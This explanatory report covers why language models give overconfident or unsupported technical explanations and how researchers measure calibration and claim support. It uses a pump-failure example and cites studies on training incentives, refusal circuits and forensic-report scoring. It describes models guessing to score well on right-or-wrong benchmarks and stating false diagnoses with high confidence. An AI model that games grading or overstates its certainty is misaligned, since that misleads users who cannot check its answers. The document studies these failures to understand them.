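# Overconfident and unsupported explanations from language models in high-stakes technical work, and how their stated confidence is tested

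## What are unsupported explanations and calibrated confidence?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer technical questions in fluent, specific prose. Some of their explanations are unsupported, meaning that nothing in the model's training or the material the user supplied establishes what they assert, though they may still be true. Many models will also state their confidence in an answer, in words or as a percentage. That confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. This report covers both subjects because a reader who cannot check an explanation has little to judge it by except how specific and how confident it sounds.

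### One answer, four faults

In an invented example, a night-shift operator asks a model why a coolant pump tripped (its protection shut it down), but supplies no logs or sensor readings. The model says it is 95% confident that debris clogged the suction strainer, the starved pump began to cavitate (vapour bubbles formed in the liquid and collapsed), and the low-pressure switch then cut the motor. In the morning, an electrician finds a worn bearing and an overheated motor, which the thermal relay had shut off.

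The claim was false, and nothing the operator had supplied supported it. The wording was far too firm for a claim without evidence. The 95% figure was very probably too high as well, but one wrong answer can't prove that, because 95% allows for one failure in twenty. Only a series of similar answers can show whether failures are more frequent.

Here the faults arrived together. Each can also turn up alone, as these variations on the case show.

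| Fault on its own | What the operator supplies | The model's answer | What turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | A log showing low suction pressure, from a sensor that has failed | "Low suction pressure tripped the pump. 80% confident." | The pressure was normal. Answers at 80% from such logs are right 80% of the time. |
| True but unsupported claim | Nothing | "Possibly a clogged strainer. 30% confident." | The strainer had clogged. Guesses at 30% are right 30% of the time. |
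| Claim that outruns its evidence | A log showing that suction pressure fell before the trip | "A clogged strainer made the pressure fall and tripped the pump. 60% confident." | The strainer had clogged. Answers at 60% are right 60% of the time. |
| Confidence too high | A log that names low suction pressure as the cause of the trip | "Low suction pressure tripped the pump. 95% confident." | It did. But answers at 95% from such logs are right only 80% of the time. |

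An *unsupported claim* is a statement that the available evidence does not establish, whether or not it is true. An *overclaim* says more, or says it more firmly, than its evidence allows. A flat assertion with no evidence fits both descriptions, so anyone who scores answers needs a rule for choosing between them. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) marks a claim "unsupported" when the evidence is too thin to back it but does not contradict it, and "overstated or incomplete" when the claim goes beyond the evidence or leaves out a qualifier that the evidence requires.

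People, including those who build tests, easily confuse whether a claim is true with whether it is supported. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference using two tests. An answer fails the first if any claim in it lacks support in the reference text. It fails the second only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific detail that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first test but passes the second. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and a question asks who holds it today. A newer name may well be correct, but the passage doesn't support it. The better answer depends on whether the user wants to know who holds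 the office now or what the passage says.

"Hallucination" is the common name for a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses it in that sense. *Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026) argues that the word wrongly places the error in perception and prefers "confabulation", which NIST, the US standards agency, also chose for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). But "confabulation" has no settled meaning either. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), it means a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from run to run. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for wrong answers that persist however the question is rephrased,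 which is nearly the opposite. Two papers that each report a "hallucination rate" may therefore have counted different things.

### What produces the answer

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The story about the strainer was generated this way, one token at a time.

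Developers build a model in two stages. The first, *pretraining*, adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements in this text are not labeled true or false, so the training data consist only of examples of fluent language. A model can learn what an explanation of a pump trip looks like from manuals and incident reports, but those documents cannot contain what happened to a particular pump last night.

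*Post-training* is the further training, after pretraining, that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample answers and use reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards outputs that earn high scores from human raters or automatic checks. One aim is to correct falsehoods left by pretraining. Kalai and colleagues report that these methods have substantially reduced hallucination, but that it persists even in the most advanced models.

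*Grounding* is the evidence an answer rests on, such as a log the user pastes in, a manual retrieved by a search, an image, or the result of a database query or other tool. It can supply facts that training could not have contained, and it lets the reader check the answer. With the event log attached, the operator can check whether any line points to the strainer. If none does, the operator can tell, without opening the pump, that the log doesn't support the answer.

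Giving a model evidence does not ensure that the evidence supports its answer, though. Das and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B. Each model wrote one forensic report on each of two Android phone cases. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and state limitations where the evidence was insufficient. The researchers split the six reports into individual claims and checked each one. Of 595 claims with factual content, 163 lacked support, while only four contradicted the evidence and four overstated it or left out a qualifier. In one of the cases, the researchers had decided beforehand that none of the 65 supplied records amounted to a reportable finding, but the models still made 48 factual claims, 38 of them unsupported.

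Six reports are too few to give a general rate, and labelling the claims took judgement (two rounds agreed on 494 of 612 claims before the team settled the rest). Still, in these reports, a reviewer who looked only for contradictions would have missed nearly every problem. Checking the citations would not have shown whether a report had the right facts, either. Llama's report on the other phone case recovered all 27 of the facts it was supposed to contain, but none of the 135 citations it needed was valid.

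### Where a confidence level comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the words or number it states, the probabilities it assigns to its own output, or how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the research into these three categories, which it calls verbalized, probability-based and consistency-based confidence. These measures can give different results. In the pump case, the model might state 95% confidence, assign a probability of 0.5 to the token "strainer" where its answer names the cause, and name the strainer in six out of ten answers.

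A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain and the only one most users see, but the model generates it like any other text. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that developers do not explicitly train models to put their confidence into words, so nothing guarantees that a stated "95%" reflects how likely the answer is to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat-trained models (3 to 9 billion parameters), when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

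Token probabilities come more directly from the model's computation, but some commercial services do not reveal them. A high probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training text, which, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) notes, is not the same as verified fact. A model may also split its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which makes it look less certain of the answer than it is.

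Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for that last problem. They sample several answers to a question, ten in their main experiments, and group them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Then they compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread. In the simplest version, this is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If all ten answers give the strainer as the cause, the entropy is 0. An even split between strainer and bearing gives about 0.69, and ten different causes give about 2.3. High entropy suggests that the model may be making the answer up. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions.

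The method's inventors acknowledge that it can miss errors a model makes consistently. If the training text contains a common misconception, a model can repeat it in ten answers out of ten and be scored as perfectly certain. Ten runs of the same model are not independent evidence. For example, if published incident reports usually blamed strainers, every run might blame the strainer for a trip that a bearing caused. The operator would learn only about pumps in general from that agreement.

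### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Whichever way one obtains a confidence level, there are separate things to ask of it.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a model diagnoses 100 pump trips at 80% confidence and 80 of the diagnoses are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is *overconfident*, because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Researchers often summarize the gap between confidence and accuracy as a single number, the expected calibration error.

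*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model that gives 90% confidence for every correct diagnosis and 60% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly.

A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a model gets 70% of its diagnoses right and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the operator decide which diagnoses to doubt. Suppose instead that it states 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. Its confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who takes 95% at face value will act on wrong diagnoses. The second model is arguably more useful, because a user with a record of past answers can learn to reject those stated at 95%, though a new user has no such record.

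A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues used it to compare confidence signals on open models of the time (LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral) across trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. Agreement in meaning averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from raw token probabilities, but it still put about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order.

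*Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. In the pump case, the best available reply was "I can't tell why the pump tripped without the event log," ideally followed by a request for the log. A model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so OpenAI counts right answers, errors and abstentions separately, whereas a plain accuracy score combines errors and abstentions. A hedged answer ("not sure, but maybe the strainer") is somewhere between an answer and an abstention. Kim and colleagues group hedged answers with abstentions as expressed uncertainty because both warn the reader.

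### What makes a setting high-stakes

Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a hallucination about the capacity limit of an elevator. In this report, a setting is high-stakes when errors can do serious harm and the reader often cannot check the answer, either because the reader lacks the expertise or because the evidence is not available when the decision is due.

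*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease consultation, reports an early medical example in which GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, was asked for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organised, but it contained two errors that only a reader who already knew how to treat the disease would have caught. It recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, which a randomized trial had shown to raise mortality in such patients compared with waiting. It also recommended treating the raised pressure in the skull with medicines, where guidelines call for draining fluid.

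That kind of detail can make matters worse. NIST warns that models also invent reasoning and citations that seem to justify an answer, which may lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Kim and colleagues note that a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. The pump operator may have asked the model because they couldn't tell a bearing failure from a blocked strainer. If they believe the strainer explanation, they may clean the strainer and restart the pump on a failing bearing.

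## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Kalai and colleagues gave the most complete answer so far in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. In their account, pretraining leaves a model prone to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Post-training could remove many of those errors by teaching the model to abstain, but the tests that developers use to compare models give almost no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher. Other researchers have found other causes, including training on human preferences and an internal mechanism by which a familiar name can stop the model from declining to answer.

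### From checking statements to generating them

Statisticians have long understood why classifiers make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues apply that knowledge to language models by proving that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and that the rate at which it generates errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate. Whatever makes statements hard to classify therefore also makes a model generate false ones.

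The proof starts from all the plausible texts a model could produce, leaving out gibberish, and splits them into valid texts (V) and errors (E). "I don't know" counts as valid. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model. It then sets up a classification test. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal probability.

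A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. For any model, it then holds that:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 is easiest to see when the classifier wrongly accepts an error. The model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the error adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

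The argument is less direct when the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts. The texts below the threshold have about the same total probability under the model as in the source of the training text, and δ measures any difference. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold must fall on errors.

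To see how large the terms are, suppose a model must give a date for a birthday that was not in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

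The term |V|/|E| is tiny here because a birthday question has so many wrong answers. It grows as the number of wrong answers falls. If a pump trip has ten possible causes and one is right, the term is 1/9, or about 0.11. For a yes-or-no question it is 1, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that works even with two options.

That leaves δ, which compares how much of the model's output lies above the threshold with how much of the training source does. Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over the training text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns. Suppose the probability of every text above the threshold is multiplied by a number *s*, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope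 of the loss with respect to *s* equals δ in size. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with δ close to zero.

Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but they are referring to how often a model produces certain texts, not to the confidence it states. A model that answers every unseen birthday with a random date has a δ of zero. They conclude in the OpenAI preprint that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ. A model can have a large δ because it answers "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, and it can still state accurate confidence levels.

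### Facts that appear only once

Some statements are easy to classify because a pattern separates the valid ones from the errors. Spelling follows such patterns, for example, and large pretrained models rarely misspell words. No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model cannot work out a birthday that was not in its training data.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training examples, divided by the number of examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The names of capital cities appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

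The result builds on Alan Turing's estimate of how much remains unseen after taking a sample. If one in five sightings in a birdwatcher's log is of a species that appears nowhere else in the log, then about one in five future sightings will probably be of a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text lacks altogether. The errors come from those missing facts, so the result does not mean that a model forgets whatever it has read only once.

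The full bound takes several amounts off the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability,

generation error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about 0.005. The next term depends heavily on the amount of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%. So "at least 20%" is a fair summary only for very large training sets. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound could not be much higher. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely bear out the relationship.

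Technical facts can be just as arbitrary. Many texts explain how low suction pressure makes a pump cavitate, so a model can learn this in much the same way it learns grammar. But only one maintenance report may record that the bearing in a particular plant's pump failed in 2019 after 14,000 hours. If a fifth of the training examples about component histories are one-offs like this, a pretrained model that answers questions about the same range of components should get roughly a fifth or more of its answers wrong, and readers could not tell which ones from how fluent they are.

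The comparison with birthdays is limited because the theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Component histories do not meet this assumption. Bearings of the same type in similar service often fail in similar ways, and a model can use this to guess better than chance. The number of possible answers also matters. With ten candidate causes, the subtracted term 2/|E| is 2/9, or 0.22, which exceeds a singleton rate of 20%, so the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. The result therefore applies more to part numbers, dates and test values than to a choice among a few failure modes.

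Some evidence from technical work suggests that rarity matters. *HalluHard* (2026) tested hallucination over several turns of conversation, including on coding tasks in different programming languages. All the models it tested hallucinated least in Python, which the paper takes as a possible further sign that models hallucinate more on niche knowledge. This result is only suggestive, since programming languages differ in more than how much has been written about them.

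Rarity does not fully explain errors, even on simple facts. Authors and publishers repeat a paper's title on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They treat this as an example of a second cause of error, a model poorly suited to the task. Their clearest example is counting letters. Their OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out in its reasoning, reliably gets the right answer, 1.

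### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say it does not know whenever it lacks the relevant fact. The second part of the account explains why developers have not fully trained models to do this.

Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is sure of 60 answers and has a one-in-four chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it can expect to score 70, with 30 errors. A test that counts only right answers will rank the guesser higher. Guessing wins even at much longer odds, since a random birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" never earns the point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer always has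 a better than zero chance of being right.

They also show this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions unchanged, then again with an instruction to make a best guess because only fully correct answers earn credit.

| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
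| Question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess if unsure | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess if unsure | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When the instruction made both models guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions had come from declining to answer. Most of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong, since guessing raised its share of right answers by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by about 56.

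Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is in ten influential tests from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". They include graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, where a model must fix a real software bug and the patch either passes the checks or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which a judge model scores replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, while a fair reply with hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

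Training can create the same incentive directly. When reinforcement learning rewards right answers and scores wrong answers the same as abstentions, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls this set-up the "always-answering" baseline. Kalai and colleagues propose including in each question a stated penalty for wrong answers, which makes abstaining worthwhile when the model is unsure.

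The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is harder to say how much it has shaped real models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on headline scores. That is plausible, but their experiments compare finished models and do not show how a model would have turned out if the leaderboards had given credit for abstaining. Their table also includes a partial counterexample. OpenAI produced a model that declined 63% of SimpleQA questions while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for it, so a developer can resist the incentive by accepting some loss of accuracy.

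### Training on human preferences

Test scores and people's preferences both influence post-training. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score the language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives confident wording higher scores, the language model will learn to write confidently.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on right and wrong answers, with and without an expression of uncertainty. All the models significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty, whereas an unbiased reward model should prefer the reverse. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at preferring it also fell, by 22.6% on average. In the pump case, "possibly a worn bearing" would be at a disadvantage against "a clogged strainer",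 although the bearing was the true cause.

In 2023, OpenAI published early evidence from GPT-4 that post-training changes calibration. It compared the probability the model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question with how often that option was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was much less so after reinforcement learning. The two plots of these results in OpenAI's preprint became a standard illustration of the effect. They cover token probabilities for the letters A to D, so they don't show how GPT-4 would have worded its confidence in an explanation.

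Later work has found the pattern in other models and narrowed down where it occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers, whatever their wording. Pretrained models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were calibrated in this sense when they answered without reasoning first. This fits the argument that calibration comes from the pretraining objective and does not require a large model. The paper also compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with two versions that had further training, one on sample answers alone and one on preferences as well, and found that post-training could break calibration. Reasoning before answering could also break it, even in a pretrained model. The suggested explanation is that calibration depends on whether the spread of possible answers is settled inside the model before it starts to write.

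*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes more broadly that instruction tuning (training on sample answers to instructions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy. It attributes part of this effect to the chat format. It cites experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own earlier output than when it came from the user. If an operator asks the model "are you sure?" about the strainer, its reply is therefore biased towards its first answer.

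Post-training may also produce errors where the model had a good chance of being right. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the probabilities behind wrong answers, adding together those of tokens that lead to the same concept. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations of instruction-tuned models, the correct concept had substantial probability, and this share rose steadily with model size. The paper attributes this to sharpening, in which instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer options. Missing knowledge, the main cause in the pretraining theory, explains these cases poorly, but it could still account for the majority of hallucinations, in which the correct concept had little probability.

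### A refusal that familiarity can switch off

In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal mechanisms that training had produced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. Their method identifies *features*, which are patterns of internal activity associated with a particular concept, and traces how features strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer.

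A language model was asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the prompt was plain text to continue, with no user and assistant roles, the model completed the sentence with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Tracing the model's internal features suggests that post-training made refusal the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any prompt in the chat format, and features for unfamiliar names add to the refusal. With a known name such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

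The researchers then switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words that signal uncertainty.

This suggests how a hallucination could occur. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which inhibited the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model refuse.

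If the mechanism works the same way with equipment, a question about a well-known make of pump would be riskier than one about an obscure make, because the name would be familiar but the particular unit's history would not. Nobody in these studies tested this. The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features much more than they naturally vary. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

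*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the central finding in a different model, Gemma-4-12B. It located a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how familiar a name is. Pushing the activity towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse every question about well-known people. Pushing it the other way removed every refusal to answer questions about unknown or invented people. Equally strong pushes in random directions never produced a refusal and only made the output incoherent.

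A model that has a signal of familiarity may not act on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found such a signal in the Bielik family of Polish models, but they refused to answer only twice in the whole experiment, both times in the 11-billion-parameter version. Given identical prompts about athletes, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented names, 28 of 42 real but obscure names, and 7 of 42 well-known names. The signal in the Bielik models also scored obscure and invented people alike, so it reflects whether a name is familiar and can't show whether the person exists.

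Whether a model guesses also depends on what it is asked about a subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on 15 relations between subjects and answers, using invented subjects so that any definite answer was a hallucination. Models often answered anyway, so an unfamiliar name alone is not enough to make them refuse. They answered more often when the relation was close to linear, meaning that one fixed calculation turns the model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. A plausible reason is that such a calculation gives a result for any name, including an invented one.

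Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same failure in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, passages that did not contain the answer, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. Using each model's scores just before it wrote its first word, they subtracted the score of the strongest opening for an abstention (such as "Unsure") from that of the strongest opening for an answer. The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

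The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so information about answerability had reached the models' output stage. Even so, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers traced the decision to typically about 5% of a model's components. Components that push towards answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining tend to be in later ones, where their effect is often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components reduced wrongly answered questions from about 30% to 20%, but increased wrongly declined ones from 32% to about 42%.

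This account is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's, in which the model refuses by default and familiarity removes the refusal. The studies used different models and different kinds of question, so both may be right. The Bielik results also suggest that some models lack a strong default refusal, and that a model has one only if post-training produced it.

A model may also say "I don't know" when it does know the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal report of early results, describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know, but it answered correctly without the preschool instruction. That instruction had strengthened the model's features for "I don't know".

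### How far the account goes

Several assumptions in the theory of Kalai and colleagues weaken it less than it might seem. One is that training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, but the theorem sets a minimum error rate, and false training text would be expected to raise the actual rate. Another is that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when it does not hold. The definition of an error is a more serious simplification. Any response with at least one falsehood counts as one error, so a report with a single wrong date counts the same as a report that invents the cause of an accident.

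The theory is weakest at explaining errors about material that the user has supplied. The models that Das and colleagues tested made unsupported claims about the phone records they were given. How often a fact appeared in training explains little here, because the relevant facts were in the prompt. The general bound still applies if the records are treated as part of the question, and it implies that a model that can't tell supported reports from unsupported ones will generate unsupported ones. But it doesn't explain why a model would fail to tell them apart when the evidence is in the prompt. OpenAI's preprint attributes some contradictions of the prompt, such as miscounted letters, to a poor model, but that doesn't explain much about how they arise in a long document.

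The argument about grading explains these cases better. If a search or a supplied log fails to settle the question, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess over "the log doesn't show the cause". OpenAI makes this point about models that can search. Nguyen and colleagues' findings are consistent with it. Their models often answered from passages that did not contain the answer, even though the models carried signs that the question was unanswerable. Because they studied only unanswerable questions, their results do not explain why a model misreads a passage that contains the answer.

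According to OpenAI, language models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain when uncertain, although the theory is commonly read as showing that hallucination is inevitable. Abstaining may be easier for a small model than for a large one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with some ability has to assess whether it can answer each one. The preprint describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theory's lower bound applies to pretrained models that stay close to the distribution of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that distribution.

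That reply shows that a model without hallucinations is possible, but a useful one must also abstain on the right questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions and still got more than half of the rest wrong.

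## How is overclaiming measured in technical question answering?

Researchers split an answer into single claims, give each claim a verdict based on the evidence the test permits, and calculate the share of claims that received each verdict. These rates depend on what counts as one claim, which evidence may support it, how to treat a true statement that the evidence doesn't contain, and who or what gives the verdict. Changing just one of these choices has moved published rates by tens of percentage points for the same answers.

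### From claims to rates

The Android forensic study by Das and colleagues describes the whole procedure for measuring overclaiming. It defines an atomic claim as one factual statement that a scorer can evaluate. "Low suction pressure tripped the pump at 02:14, probably because debris had clogged the strainer" contains three claims: what tripped the pump, when it tripped, and what probably caused the low pressure. Scorers split a compound sentence only where each part keeps its meaning and context.

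The word "probably" has to stay with the claim about the debris, or a cautious answer will look like a firm one. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, guards against this with a prompt that requires every name, number, date and qualifier to appear in one of the resulting claims. Language models can split answers into claims fairly reliably. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) splits answers to attach a confidence level to each claim. Two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers, and found that one misrepresented its answer and that the model had missed three claims.

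Das and colleagues then give each claim one of five verdicts. Suppose the pump operator supplies an event log covering the ten minutes before the trip.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (S) | The evidence backs the claim | "Suction pressure fell before the trip." |
| Unsupported (U) | The evidence neither backs the claim nor conflicts with it | "Debris had clogged the strainer." |
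| Contradicted (C) | The evidence conflicts with the claim | "The pump tripped at 03:14." |
| Overstated or incomplete (O) | The claim goes beyond the evidence or leaves out a necessary qualifier | "Suction pressure was low for an hour before the trip." |
| Excluded (X) | The text makes no factual claim | "Summary of findings" |

When more than one verdict could apply to a claim, scorers choose the one that comes first in this order: excluded, contradicted, overstated, supported, unsupported. The log partly supports the claim about an hour of low pressure, so both "overstated" and "supported" could apply, and scorers mark the claim as overstated.

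With *N* = S + U + C + O, which leaves out the excluded text, the rates are:

- grounding rate = S / *N*
- unsupported rate = U / *N*
- contradiction rate = C / *N*
- hallucination rate = (U + C) / *N*
- overclaim rate = O / *N*

An answer might make ten factual claims, of which six are supported, two unsupported, one contradicted and one overstated. Its grounding rate would be 0.6, its unsupported rate 0.2, its contradiction rate 0.1 and its overclaim rate 0.1. Its hallucination rate would be 0.3, because that rate counts both unsupported and contradicted claims. The grounding, hallucination and overclaim rates therefore add up to 1.

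The names "hallucination rate" and "overclaim rate" can mislead. The hallucination rate includes unsupported claims, which may be true, and the overclaim rate leaves out claims with no support at all, however firmly the model states them.

How the scorer splits an answer into claims also affects the rates, even though the answer stays the same. If the scorer divides the overstated claim into "suction pressure was low before the trip" and "it was low for an hour", the log supports the first claim but not the second. The answer now has eleven claims, the overclaim rate drops from 0.1 to 0, and the hallucination rate rises from 0.3 to 0.36.

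Applied to the six forensic reports, the formulas give these percentages:

| Reports | Factual claims | Grounding | Unsupported | Contradiction | Hallucination | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 223 | 71.7 | 26.0 | 1.3 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 0 | 40.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 227 | 78.9 | 20.3 | 0.4 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| Case with 27 reportable facts | 547 | 76.1 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 23.4 | 0.5 |
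| Case with no reportable facts | 48 | 16.7 | 79.2 | 2.1 | 81.3 | 2.1 |
| All six reports | 595 | 71.3 | 27.4 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 0.7 |

The 0.7% overclaim rate understates how often the models went beyond the evidence, because more than a quarter of their claims had no support in it and were counted as "unsupported" instead.

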